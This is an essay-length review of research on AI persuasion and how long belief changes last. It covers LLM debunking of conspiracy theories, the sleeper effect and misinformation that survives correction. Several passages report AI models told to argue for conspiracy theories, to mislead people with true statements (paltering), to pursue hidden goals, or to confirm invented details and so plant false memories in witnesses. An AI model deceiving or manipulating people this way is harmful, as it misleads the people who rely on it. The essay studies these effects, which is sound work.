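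The table's most important result for legitimacy comes from the condition in which participants knew the AI's purpose. In the original study, people knew they were talking to an AI, but the researchers presented it as neutral while instructing it to change their minds. Participants might fairly object to this small deception if they discovered it. When participants knew the aim in advance, belief still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference from the baseline was well within the range of chance. Deference to a machine doesn't explain much of the effect either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues also worked on people who thought the AI was human. The participants seem, on the whole, to have responded to reasons they could consider for themselves.

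They may not have been able to check those reasons. Someone who reads that the flag on the Moon hung from a horizontal rod can see at once that this would explain why it appears to fly, but he has to trust the AI or look it up to learn whether the rod existed. *Just the Facts* shows that people respond to specific, relevant claims, and an invented claim can be just as specific. Readers may also miss most flaws in an argument, as the students in Nijmegen did when they failed to notice those planted in the arguments for an oral exam.

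Both experiments also measured belief only before and right after the conversation. They explain the immediate fall, but they can't show that evidence made it last. The people who heard only stories and appeals to feeling may have kept their smaller change just as long.

### Asking about a different event

A belief about the Moon landing may stay changed for two months partly because nothing happens to disturb it. Beliefs about recent news are a harder test. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. After another violent event, they asked the same people what they thought of it.

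The Trump experiment included 472 people with conspiratorial views of the attack, and the Kirk experiment included 1,042. Half discussed their views with a version of Google's Gemini model, a quarter read a list of 15 checked facts, and the rest argued with the AI about cats and dogs. The debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points more than the argument about pets in both experiments, and by about 6 points more than the list of facts. This is roughly half the effect the same method had on older theories, which is unsurprising because little was yet known about the attacks. After the attack on Trump, the AI relied less on facts and more on urging people to wait for them. A participant could then have good reason to become less sure even if no one knew whether the theory was true.

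The AI was also less accurate here. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model insisted that Kirk had not been murdered, even though the researchers had given it the facts of the case. Only seven of those conversations involved people classed as conspiracy believers, and leaving them out did not substantially change the immediate results.

Two months after the first attack on Trump, police charged a gunman found hiding on Trump's property with attempted assassination. Of the believers in the first experiment, 270 answered questions about this second incident. Those who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth (odds ratio 0.52). The result held when the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned.

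The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was larger and had a preregistered analysis. In late September 2025, a man attacked a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan with gunfire and arson. Between 11 and 19 days later, 872 of the believers from the Kirk experiment rated conspiratorial claims about the attack. The debunking conversation had no detectable effect on these ratings. People assigned to it scored only 0.46 points lower than the others, with a confidence interval from 3.30 points lower to 2.37 points higher. They did score 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as the belief that small secret groups control world politics, but this difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044). After the researchers adjusted for who had returned, it shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

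The follow-ups tested whether participants had learned to be warier of conspiracy theories in general, and the evidence that they had is weak and mixed. Nobody asked them again about Trump's first attacker or about Kirk, so their changed opinions on those events may have lasted.

### The persistence coefficient

Because the comparison between groups might miss a small effect, the researchers had planned a second analysis of the Kirk follow-up. It ignores which group a person was in and looks at how far that person's belief moved during the first session. In simplified form, it fits this equation to everyone's answers:

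belief at follow-up = a + b × (belief before) + c × (belief straight after)

The number c is the persistence coefficient. Suppose two people both start at 70, and one finishes the session at 50 while the other stays at 70. If c is 0.12, the equation predicts that the first will score 2.4 points lower at the follow-up, or 12% of the 20-point difference. The coefficient was 0.12 for beliefs about the church attack and 0.19 for general conspiracy beliefs. Both figures were statistically significant, so this analysis looks much more encouraging than the comparison between groups.

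Costello and colleagues call this result only suggestive, and it is not a causal estimate. They randomly assigned people to conversations but could not randomize who changed their minds by 20 points. People who moved a long way may have already differed from those who didn't in ways the first rating failed to capture. The researchers think this is unlikely to matter much, because only a few minutes separated the first two ratings.

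Ordinary imprecision in the ratings may be a bigger problem than they allow. Suppose that a woman's real level of suspicion is 60, but she happens to put the slider at 75 the first time. On the second try she puts it at 60, and a month later she gives 60 again. Nothing has changed her mind, yet the equation counts a 15-point fall that lasted. The size of this effect is easy to work out for a simple case. If steady opinion accounts for 80% of the variation in ratings and random noise for the other 20%, any two ratings will have a correlation of 0.8. When nobody's opinion changes at all, and the follow-up repeats the original question, the equation gives:

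c = 0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.44

A persistence coefficient of 44% can appear even when there was no persuasion. A question about a different event would give a lower coefficient, but still one above zero. The coefficient also did not differ significantly between people who had discussed Kirk with the AI and those who had not. The researchers expected this because they think any change should persist to a similar degree whatever caused it, but noise would produce the same pattern. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and that comparison showed no effect for the church attack.

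### Would the same conversations have failed against a true theory?

The original experiment on established theories remains the strongest of these cases. The AI argued for conclusions that were nearly always true, because nearly all the theories were false or lacked support. Its evidence was mostly accurate, and most of the change in belief remained after two months. It is less certain that the persuasion depended on whether a theory was true. The researchers told the AI to argue against whatever theory a participant named, so it would have tried to talk someone out of a true belief if they had named a real conspiracy.

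In 1.2% of cases, perhaps 26 people, the participant named a conspiracy that was undoubtedly real, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of experiments in mind control. The conversation did not significantly lower belief among them, and this result differed significantly from the one for other theories. Persuasion that tracks the truth should produce this pattern. But the evidence is weak because the group was so small. The estimated change was a rise of 6.5 points, with a confidence interval from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise. MK Ultra is also an easy test, since the programme is famous and the model's training data would describe it as real. If someone had told the AI about it while it was still secret, most of the available evidence would have been official denials.

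The experiment helps estimate the numerator of the likelihood ratio, the probability that a change lasts when the persuasion tracked the truth, but not the denominator, the probability that it lasts when the persuasion did not. The control conversations did not try to change anyone's mind about a conspiracy theory, and the version without evidence used no false evidence and had no follow-up. Estimating the denominator requires an AI that argues just as fluently for something false, as it did when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) reversed the instructions in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

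## AI systems that argued for falsehoods, and how long the false beliefs lasted

In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told AI models to argue either for a conspiracy theory ("bunking") or against one ("debunking"). In the first experiment, each participant described a theory they felt unsure about. The researchers kept only people who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100, and randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. The model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with most of its safeguards removed and instructions that allowed it to lie.

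Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory ("bunking") and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it ("debunking"). The standard version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, was also about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. Participants had little sense that anything was wrong. Those who heard the case for the theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative than did those who heard the case against it, and their trust in AI rose more.

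Debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for bunking. Those 16% contributed at least 6.4 points (16% × 40) to debunking's average shift of 12.1 points, which is more than half. Most of bunking's effect came from smaller changes. A very large shift was about 2.3 times as likely when the AI argued against the theory (16 ÷ 7), so such a shift is modest evidence that the persuader was arguing for the truth.

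But the accurate side in these experiments nearly always argued for disbelief, which may be easier to reach in one step than belief. One fact can disprove a theory about a faked photograph, whereas one suspicious detail makes it only a little more likely. Separating the effect of accuracy from the effect of arguing for disbelief would require many conspiracies that really happened, and participants seldom name those.

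### Misleading people with true statements

In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. Bunking then raised belief by only 4.8 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.2.

Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of bunking conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed. Often it started to, then went through the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. These conversations lowered belief by about 14 points. Without them, the average rise works out to roughly 8 points, still about 3 points smaller than the effect of debunking.

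Few of those 8 points can have come from lies. An automated fact-checker gave the claims on both sides an average accuracy score of about 90 out of 100. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues say the model seems to have been paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Suppose the landlord had replaced all the lead pipes in Daniel's building in 1995. A salesman could tell Daniel truthfully that the building dates from 1910, that builders of that time often used lead, and that a family in the next street had a bad test result. If he leaves out the new pipes, Daniel will probably reach a false conclusion.

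Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, is not legitimate persuasion because it deceives, even though the listener can assess every reason he hears. A fact-checker who takes claims one at a time, as the one in the original debunking study did, would miss it because each claim is true. Outright lies may not have made the model much more persuasive, even when it was free to tell them. In the first experiment, the quarter of bunking conversations (those in which the model argued for a conspiracy theory) with the most accurate claims raised belief by 13.4 points, almost exactly the overall average. The researchers did not assign accuracy at random, so those conversations may have involved theories with more true material to draw on.

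Across several leading models, arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage over arguing for falsehoods when the instructions permitted lying. One of these models, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, so the danger depends partly on how a company trains its model. Debunking conspiracy theories greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while promoting the theories had little effect, perhaps because people hesitate to repeat in public a claim they have only half accepted.

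### Why nobody followed the false beliefs

The original debunking study questioned people again after two months. The bunking experiments have no comparable follow-up data because, before the session ended, the researchers corrected everyone they had misled. Participants first read that the AI might have given them false information and answered questions to show they had understood. They then talked to a second AI, which had the whole first conversation and the first model's instructions and was instructed to rebut each false claim in detail.

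The correction was made for ethical reasons, because a researcher who persuades several hundred people that a vaccine is part of a plot can't decently leave them believing it for two months. But the correction also removed the false belief, so no one could measure how long that belief would have lasted. Questioning the same people two months later would show how long the correction lasted instead.

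This comparison would test the inference most directly, but it is missing. Without it, the probability that illegitimate persuasion produces lasting belief change could be almost anything, so durability might be very good evidence of legitimacy or no evidence at all.

Other studies of AI manipulation also don't show how long the effects lasted. Akbulut and colleagues had a Gemini model pursue hidden goals in conversations about policy, money and health, then immediately debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. For some of them, the model had a hidden aim, such as encouraging spending or dependence on the AI. Shen and colleagues also explained the deception fully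 at the end, and did not measure how long the changes lasted.

Bunking gave people detailed and relevant material to think about, and they thought well of it, so Petty and Cacioppo's model would predict that much of the change should last. But Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that true beliefs may last longer, because debunking produced more of the very large changes, though they say this needs more research. After a large change, more has to fade before someone returns to their original belief, but nobody has shown that these large changes also fade more slowly.

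### Surviving correction instead of surviving time

The researchers could measure how well each kind of belief stood up to correction. After the corrective conversation with the second AI, people who had been through bunking typically believed the theory slightly less than they had at the start. In the fourth experiment, participants in the debunking condition also had a corrective conversation, and the fall in their belief persisted afterwards.

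On this evidence, correction separated the true conclusions from the false ones, while elapsed time has not yet done so. There is good reason to expect this in general, because people who hear nothing new about a claim for two months may keep a false belief as easily as a true one. A competent correction gives them evidence, and an honest corrector will find much more to rebut in a case for a false theory than in a case against it.

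*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), shows that people struggle to tell a reliable AI adviser from an unreliable one when they don't learn the correct answers. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one only 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right persuaded them no more often, at 38%.

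The questions were hard enough that students in a trial run chose the correct answer out of two only 47% of the time, so most participants had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the adviser's. Arguing for the truth helped an adviser only when the participant was already very confident. People who enjoy effortful thinking were the best at resisting, which fits older research on need for cognition. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Someone whose belief lasts two months without any outside check is in much the same position as the participants who never saw the answers.

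However, a belief's survival after correction is evidence that it is true only if the corrector is more likely to be right than the original persuader, or if the person hears capable opponents from several sides. In Nozick's story of the assassinated dictator, the readers who accept the media's false "correction" give up a true belief. If an AI can promote false beliefs as well as it debunks them, someone could also use it to "correct" a true belief by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

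The corrector in these experiments also had advantages that would be rare elsewhere. It had exact information about what the first AI had said and been told to do. The researchers had just told participants that the first AI might have misled them, and participants had good reason to trust the researchers on this. Some people may have lowered their rating mainly because they could now tell what the researchers wanted to hear.

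The correction came within minutes, in the same session, before participants could build on the new belief, defend it to a friend or act on it. They had also started out undecided. A person who has believed a theory for ten years, or who hears the rebuttal a month late, might react quite differently, and in many other experiments misinformation has continued to influence people after a correction. The average belief can also fall below its starting point while a minority of participants keep their full increase.

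### Witnesses who remembered things that had not happened

One research team did leave people misled for a week. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security-camera film of an armed robbery at a shop. After a few minutes of Pac-Man, 50 of them served as a control group and were not questioned at this stage. Another 50 answered a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which presupposed something that was not in the film. One was whether there was a security camera at the spot where the robbers dropped off the car, although the robbers had come on foot.

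The remaining 100 got the same questions from what they believed was an AI police chatbot. For half, the chatbot only asked the questions. For the other half, it also used GPT-4 to reply to each answer, with instructions to confirm the false details and add to them. If a witness agreed that there had been a camera by the car, the chatbot praised their attention and explained how useful the footage would be. When one witness wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have" and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo. The witness later reported seeing it.

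All 200 then answered questions about the film, and 194 answered them again a week later. The procedure included no correction in between. Chan and colleagues counted a false memory whenever someone leaned towards yes on one of the five false details.

| How the witness was questioned | False memories at once (out of 5) | A week later | Share of the gap from the control group that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
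| Not at all (control) | 0.54 | 1.02 | – |
| Written form | 1.08 | 1.46 | 81% |
| Chatbot with fixed questions | 1.34 | 1.42 | 50% |
| Chatbot that replied to answers | 1.82 | 1.84 | 64% |

The chatbot that replied produced more than three times as many false memories as no questioning, and significantly more than the form or the fixed questions. The number had hardly changed a week later, and Chan and colleagues suggest that the livelier conversation strengthened the memories.

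That explanation is less convincing because the control group's false memories nearly doubled over the week, which shrank the gap between the two groups from 1.28 to 0.82. The retention ratio is therefore about 0.64, and because only six people dropped out, attrition can hardly have affected it. By the same calculation, the plain written form had a smaller effect than either chatbot, but a larger share of it lasted. The chatbot clearly created more false memories, but with about 50 people in each group, the gap of 0.82 has a margin of error of nearly half a memory either way, and none of the ratios is precise enough to show which method's false memories were more durable.

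The witnesses' confidence in their false memories followed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 3, it averaged 1.02 at first and 1.12 a week later among people who had talked to the chatbot that replied, compared with 0.48 and 0.68 in the control group. The difference was still significant after a week. Any counted false memory scored at least 1, so averages this low must include zeros where there was no false memory. The measure therefore partly reflects how many false memories there were.

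The experiment is the right kind of test of durability. The questions would have implied a getaway car whatever the film had shown, so the process did not track the truth. It was also illegitimate, because the chatbot invented evidence and used the authority of the police. A substantial part of the effect remained after a week, so the case belongs with Ruth and Daniel in the lower left box of the table. But the experiment can't supply the missing figure for bunking, because a week is much shorter than two months and a mistaken memory of a stranger's tattoo differs from a belief about how the world works. The researchers could presumably leave the false memory uncorrected because nothing important in anyone's life depends on such a detail.

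Misleading questions can distort a memory for at least a week, even when no AI is involved. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, recall a 1974 experiment in which people watched a film of a car accident. The researchers then asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with "hit" instead. A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were more likely to remember broken glass, though the film showed none. Elizabeth Loftus ran that experiment and also worked on the chatbot study. More recently, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, in *The misinformation effect*, repeated another of the early experiments online, using a car accident staged in a video game. They describe the effect as robust and its causes as still in dispute.

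The chatbot result is best treated as an early one, because the follow-up work has not repeated its week-long delay. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, some of whom worked on the first study, had 180 people read an article. Some then discussed it with a chatbot that slipped in false details, and they formed more false memories than people who read a misleading summary. That supports the claim that conversation is a powerful way to mislead, but the study tested only immediate recall, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*. The misleading chatbot also lowered people's confidence in their accurate memories, which had not happened in the robbery experiment.

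In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) had 28 people write a witness statement about a filmed robbery with help from GPT, and questioned them an hour later. People who used the ordinary version of GPT judged the intruder more harshly than those whose version followed a standard protocol for interviewing witnesses. The study had no group that wrote without AI, so it can't show whether the AI created false memories, let alone whether they lasted.

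No one had tried to mislead the witnesses in the control group, so the rise there needs another explanation. They had encountered the false details only in the first round of test questions, which asked, for instance, whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo. Chan and colleagues suggest that people confused what they had seen with what they had come across or imagined afterwards. After a week, a witness may still find the idea of a tattoo familiar but no longer remember that it came from a question.

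## The sleeper effect: messages that persuade more after a delay

Forgetting where an idea came from might also make a message more persuasive than it was at first. The psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield first reported this in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). The US Army had shown soldiers a series of films called *Why We Fight* during the Second World War and asked researchers to find out whether the films worked.

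### What the soldiers kept and what they forgot

One of the films was *The Battle of Britain*, about the air war of 1940. The researchers gave questionnaires on facts and opinions to soldiers who had seen it and to others who had not. They questioned some men five days after the showing and others after nine weeks.

The Social Science Research Council, which sponsored the book, summarised its findings in a notice. The films taught soldiers many facts, changed their opinions less and had little or no effect on their motivation. When the researchers followed up one film, the men had forgotten facts at the usual rate, but some changes of opinion had not faded and a few had grown. According to PsyBlog's *Sleeper Effect In Psychology*, men who saw *The Battle of Britain* had little extra sympathy for the British after five days but more after nine weeks. Hovland and his colleagues called this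 delayed increase the sleeper effect.

These soldiers had moved closer to the film's conclusion while forgetting some of the facts that supported it. The conclusion could still be right, but their firmer opinions didn't show that they understood the evidence better.

The finding was also less reliable than its fame suggests. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, point out that it rested on only some of the opinion questions, and that the researchers gave no rule for predicting which ones would show it. If a film has no lasting effect on any of twenty opinions, the gap between viewers and non-viewers will still be wider at the second measurement for about ten of them by chance.

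Hovland and his colleagues offered four explanations. The most influential was that soldiers had distrusted the film's source and later forgotten it. To test the role of trust, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people identical texts attributed to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. The four topics included antihistamines, atomic submarines and the future of cinemas. Agreement with the distrusted texts rose slightly on all four, but no increase was large enough to rule out chance.

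### Rising belief and slower fading

Researchers use "sleeper effect" for two patterns. In an absolute sleeper effect, people who had a reason to doubt a message believe it more at the follow-up than they did at first, and belief rises less or not at all in a control group. In a relative sleeper effect, belief in the message need not rise, but it fades less when the source is distrusted than when the source is trusted.

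Suppose everyone starts at 40 on a 100-point scale. A trusted source moves people to 60, and a distrusted source moves them to 45. Two months later, both groups are at 45. This is only a relative sleeper effect, because the difference between the sources has disappeared without either group becoming more persuaded. The effect would be absolute if the distrusted source had left people at 40 and they later rose to 47 while a control group stayed at 40.

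A third pattern can look like a sleeper effect. A distrusted speaker may annoy people so much that they move away from the conclusion, from 40 to 35 for example, and then drift back as the annoyance passes. Psychologists call the initial move a boomerang effect, and the return to 40 shows only that this effect has worn off.

### Two explanations

Hovland and Weiss expected people to have forgotten the untrustworthy source by the follow-up, but most could still name it. They therefore proposed that people remember both the message and its source but lose the connection between them. In a later book, Hovland and his colleagues wrote that people "remember what was said without thinking about who said it". On this dissociation account, a reader who has just finished the text can't think of its claim without also thinking of its source, so she rejects it. The link weakens over the following weeks.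 When someone then asks her opinion, she thinks of the arguments but not the source, although she could still name it if asked.

*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) proposed differential decay instead. In this account, the message and the discounting cue (the warning or other reason for doubt) push belief in opposite directions, and people never properly combine the two in memory. Their effects are nearly equal at first, so belief hardly moves. Both effects then weaken, but the cue's weakens faster. This should happen mainly when the cue comes second, because information that people meet first tends to last longer.

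Daniel's tap water can show how this works. Suppose he starts out 40% sure that the water is unsafe. The salesman's brown glass would raise that by 20 points, but a neighbour tells him straight afterwards that the salesman's firm has a conviction for faking tests, which lowers it by 20. Every two weeks, the demonstration keeps 80% of its remaining effect and the warning keeps 50%. After n such periods:

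Daniel's belief = 40 + 20 × 0.8ⁿ − 20 × 0.5ⁿ

| Weeks since the demonstration | Effect of the demonstration | Effect of the warning | Daniel's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +20.0 | −20.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | +16.0 | −10.0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | +12.8 | −5.0 | 47.8 |
| 8 | +8.2 | −1.3 | 46.9 |
| 16 | +3.4 | −0.1 | 43.3 |

After eight weeks, Daniel's belief is almost 7 points higher than on the day of the demonstration, even though he has learned nothing since and both effects have only shrunk.

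The retention ratio is undefined in this case because the immediate effect is zero. If the warning had lowered his belief by 18 points instead of 20, the immediate effect would be 2 points and the effect after eight weeks about 7, a ratio of roughly 3.5. Someone who took a high ratio as a sign of good reasons would rate this demonstration above almost any honest argument.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart by experiment. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) note in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* that researchers cannot show conclusively whether a memory is gone or only hard to retrieve. Under either explanation, the person judges the claim without recalling the reason to doubt it.

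### Failed replications and a recipe that worked

In 1974, Gillig and Greenwald found that about three-quarters of the recent social psychology textbooks on their own shelves presented the sleeper effect as established. But in the studies published since the Army research, they found no statistically significant delayed rise in belief after a message from a distrusted source. The studies had found relative effects, in which the gap between trusted and distrusted sources narrows over time, largely because trusted messages lose their influence.

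Gillig and Greenwald's own seven attempts, with 656 people, also failed to produce a sleeper effect. Participants watched videotaped arguments against the widespread use of penicillin, against annual medical check-ups or in favour of massive doses of vitamin C. In the first two attempts, the distrusted source was a "nature therapist" who generally opposed drugs and modern medicine. In later ones, the researchers told people that the content was not necessarily factual. Agreement was practically the same 10 to 14 days later. Combined, the seven attempts had a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point on the 15-point scale.

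In 1978 Charles Gruder and colleagues replied that such experiments had not met the conditions for the effect. The message has to be persuasive by itself, the cue has to cancel that persuasion completely, and people have to stop associating the cue with the message before the message itself stops persuading them. Gruder's team had students read a long case against the four-day working week and underline the important arguments. Afterwards, the students saw a note saying that the message was false. They then rated how trustworthy the message's source was before giving their own opinion.

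The table gives the results of two experiments in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 0.4 would be 10 points. Some of the cues were statements meant to provoke reactance, the resentment people feel when someone tries to push them into an opinion.

| Message and discounting cue | Initial effect despite the cue | Later rise |
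|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Working week, disclaimer | −0.01 | 0.44 |
| Turning at red lights, disclaimer | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Disclaimer that did not repeat the conclusion | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Reactance statement | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Disclaimer that repeated the conclusion | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Reactance statement and disclaimer that repeated the conclusion | −0.02 | 0.39 |
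| Reactance statement and disclaimer that did not repeat it | 0.07 | 0.44 |

Belief later rose by about 0.4 where the cue had cancelled nearly all of the initial persuasion, and rose less or stayed the same where it had not. In the second experiment, at most 6% of the students remembered the disclaimer at the follow-up. Forgetting, the explanation Hovland and Weiss had abandoned, may therefore fit this case better than dissociation.

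Pratkanis and colleagues then looked for a procedure that reliably produced the effect. In 16 experiments, 478 people read short messages on a computer and gave their opinions at various points in the same session. Only five of 26 tests produced a significant sleeper effect, and in four of those five the discounting cue followed the message. One of the five effects disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment almost exactly. In a seventeenth experiment, they used Gruder's materials and waited six weeks. Belief rose by 0.30 standard deviations when the discounting cue came after the message and fell by 0.08 when it came before. This may help explain why Gillig and Greenwald failed to find the effect seven times in 1974, since they had described the source before presenting the message.

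### The evidence combined

Kumkale and Albarracín pooled 72 data sets from 24 reports. On average, belief in messages with a discounting cue rose by 0.08 standard deviations, while belief in messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21. Belief also rose by 0.08 in control groups that had seen no message, so overall the sleeper effect appeared only relative to the decline for trusted sources.

An absolute effect of about 0.25, or about 6 points on the 100-point scale used above, did appear under narrower conditions. Belief rose when the cue followed the message and people were well placed to think about the message because they had read it more than once, knew the subject or had a stake in the outcome. Careful thought, which should help good arguments last, therefore also helps a discredited message persuade people after the warning's effect fades.

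That average comes from a narrow set of experiments. The analysis had ten datasets in which people had a stake in the topic and the cue came last. Seven came from Gruder's team and two from a replication by Pratkanis and colleagues. Eight of the ten used a message about the four-day working week. Kumkale and Albarracín found that their conclusions held without the experiments by Pratkanis and colleagues, but that check still included Gruder's results. There is good evidence that the effect can occur, but much less on how often it would occur with other messages.

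Across 26 sets of data, the later rise was also larger where the initial effect was smaller, as in Gruder's table. The slope was −0.48, meaning that a group with 0.10 more initial persuasion rose by about 0.05 less. Some of this would happen by chance, since unusually low first scores tend to rise at the next measurement, as in the Stockholm essay experiment. Kumkale and Albarracín put the correlation between people's first and second answers at 0.42. If luck were the only reason that initial effects differed, and the message and control groups were of equal size, the expected slope would be:

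(0.42 − 1) ÷ 2 = −0.29

The observed slope is steeper, but with a standard error of 0.16 it is not clearly different from this figure. The initial effects in the 26 sets also varied no more than expected by chance. So the claim that a cue must cancel the message completely makes theoretical sense, but this correlation supports it less than it seems to.

### Weak arguments from an impressive source

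Most research on the sleeper effect assumes that people remember arguments better than who made them. The reverse can also happen, since many people can remember that a politician seemed capable without recalling a single proposal. *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2017) tested whether a good impression of a speaker could outlast a poor impression of the arguments.

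In their first experiment, 215 students read campaign advertisements for an invented student party. Some read about candidates who were experienced students of politics and law but had weak proposals, such as spending unused tuition fees on banquets for the student government. These students were initially close to neutral about voting for the party. The researchers then asked some of them about the candidates and others about the proposals, and measured their attitudes again about 45 minutes later. On a scale from −5 to +5, support rose by 0.40 among those who had concentrated on the candidates and fell by 0.26 among those who had concentrated on the proposals. When unimpressive candidates made strong proposals, support rose by 0.55 among students who had concentrated on the proposals, which is the traditional sleeper effect.

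A second experiment, with 74 students, gave similar results and also tested their memory. Those who had studied the candidates' advertisement more closely remembered more about the candidates and less about the proposals. Differences in what the students remembered seemed to account for part of the change in attitude. However, they took the memory test after giving their final opinions, and may have recalled whatever fitted those opinions.

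The third experiment used a real issue and a longer delay. Students in Turkey read a professor's case for joining the European Union, which rested on minor benefits such as better labelling of fish. A week later, support had risen by 0.44 points among students who had rated the professor's expertise and trustworthiness after reading. It had barely changed among students who had read the case without rating the professor (up 0.02) or had read nothing (down 0.09).

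These shifts were small and appeared only when the researchers drew attention to the source. But they are a problem for anyone who relies on delay to filter out bad arguments. The students in Turkey had read true claims and could see how little those claims mattered. A week later, the students who had thought about the professor were more convinced by the same weak case.

### Judging later with less information

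People often recommend sleeping on a decision because a delay can let excitement, pressure and other influences unrelated to the evidence wear off. But people may also forget a warning about the source, or that the arguments were poor, while still remembering the claim. Someone who reconsiders after two months may therefore have less relevant information than on the first day. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (Grady, Ditto and Loftus, 2021) applies the same reasoning to warnings on false news.

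The reason for doubting a message may have been bad. A soldier who dismissed an accurate film merely because the Army had made it would get closer to the truth by forgetting who made it. But people can forget good warnings as easily as bad ones, so a rise in belief can't show which kind a person has forgotten. Whether the warning was good depends on what it said and whether it was correct.

Written notes can partly counter the sleeper effect. In a 1953 experiment by Herbert Kelman and Hovland, agreement with a distrusted speaker fell by 0.21 standard deviations when the researchers reminded people of the speaker just before the second measurement, and rose by 0.11 when they did not. Neither change was statistically significant, but their directions fit both explanations of the effect. An overseer who plans to reconsider an AI system's argument in a month could create a similar reminder by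 writing down every objection now and reading the list before deciding.

The sleeper effect is too small and too dependent on specific conditions to explain most lasting beliefs. It requires a persuasive message and a reason for doubt that is strong at first and then fades, and even then many experiments have failed to produce it. More often, people accept a case from someone trustworthy and gradually lose some of their conviction. Both the delayed gain and the gradual loss in belief can happen without new evidence about whether the claim is true.

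## The continued influence effect: misinformation that survives correction

The sleeper effect depends on people losing track of a reason for doubt. But a false claim can also keep influencing people who clearly remember its retraction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and the classic demonstration uses a short story about a warehouse fire.

### The empty closet

A. L. Wilkes and M. Leatherbarrow used the story of a warehouse fire in a 1988 experiment. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, at the University of Michigan, then built a series of experiments on it, which became well known through their 1994 article. In an earlier paper, *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) gave 64 students a booklet of 13 short messages, one per page, about the investigation of a fire at a stationery warehouse. The students could not turn back to earlier pages.

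Early in the booklet, a message says a storage closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. A later message from a police investigator says the closet was empty. Some students read this correction on the very next page and others near the end of the booklet. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and answered a questionnaire. On it they had to recall facts and also infer, for example, why the fire was so intense, what could have caused the explosions and why an insurer might refuse to pay. A coder who did not know which booklet each student had read counted the inferences that fitted a story of carelessly stored paint and gas.

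| When the correction came | Conclusions that fitted careless storage | Direct references to the paint or gas | Students who recalled the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the next page | 4.0 | 3.5 | 91% |
| Near the end | 3.5 | 2.7 | 100% |
| No false report (control) | 1.3 | 1.0 | – |

All but a few of the students recalled the correction, and the pattern was the same when Johnson and Seifert excluded those few. A student could blame the explosions on gas cylinders and report, on the same questionnaire, that the closet had been empty.

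One possible explanation was that people draw conclusions from a false claim while they still believe it, then fail to revise them all when the correction arrives. If so, an immediate correction should have worked much better than a late one, but it worked no better. The students who read the correction on the next page had not yet heard about any explosions or toxic fumes, so they seem to have used the gas cylinders to explain these after learning that there were no cylinders.

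### Another cause for the fire

Reading about paint and gas might alone have put them in the students' minds. To test this, Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave some students a version in which a shop across the street sold both products. Of these students, 80% remembered what the shop sold, but they drew an average of only 1.13 conclusions involving paint or gas. Students who had read that the materials were in the closet drew 3.88 without a correction and 3.40 with one. So the claim was influential because it explained the fire. The correction removed only about a sixth of that influence (0.48 of 2.75), and this reduction was not statistically significant.

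In a second experiment, with 81 students, some booklets offered a different explanation. Firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags near the bales of paper, along with several suspicious empty steel drums.

| What the booklet contained | Conclusions that fitted paint and gas | Conclusions that fitted arson | Direct references to the paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
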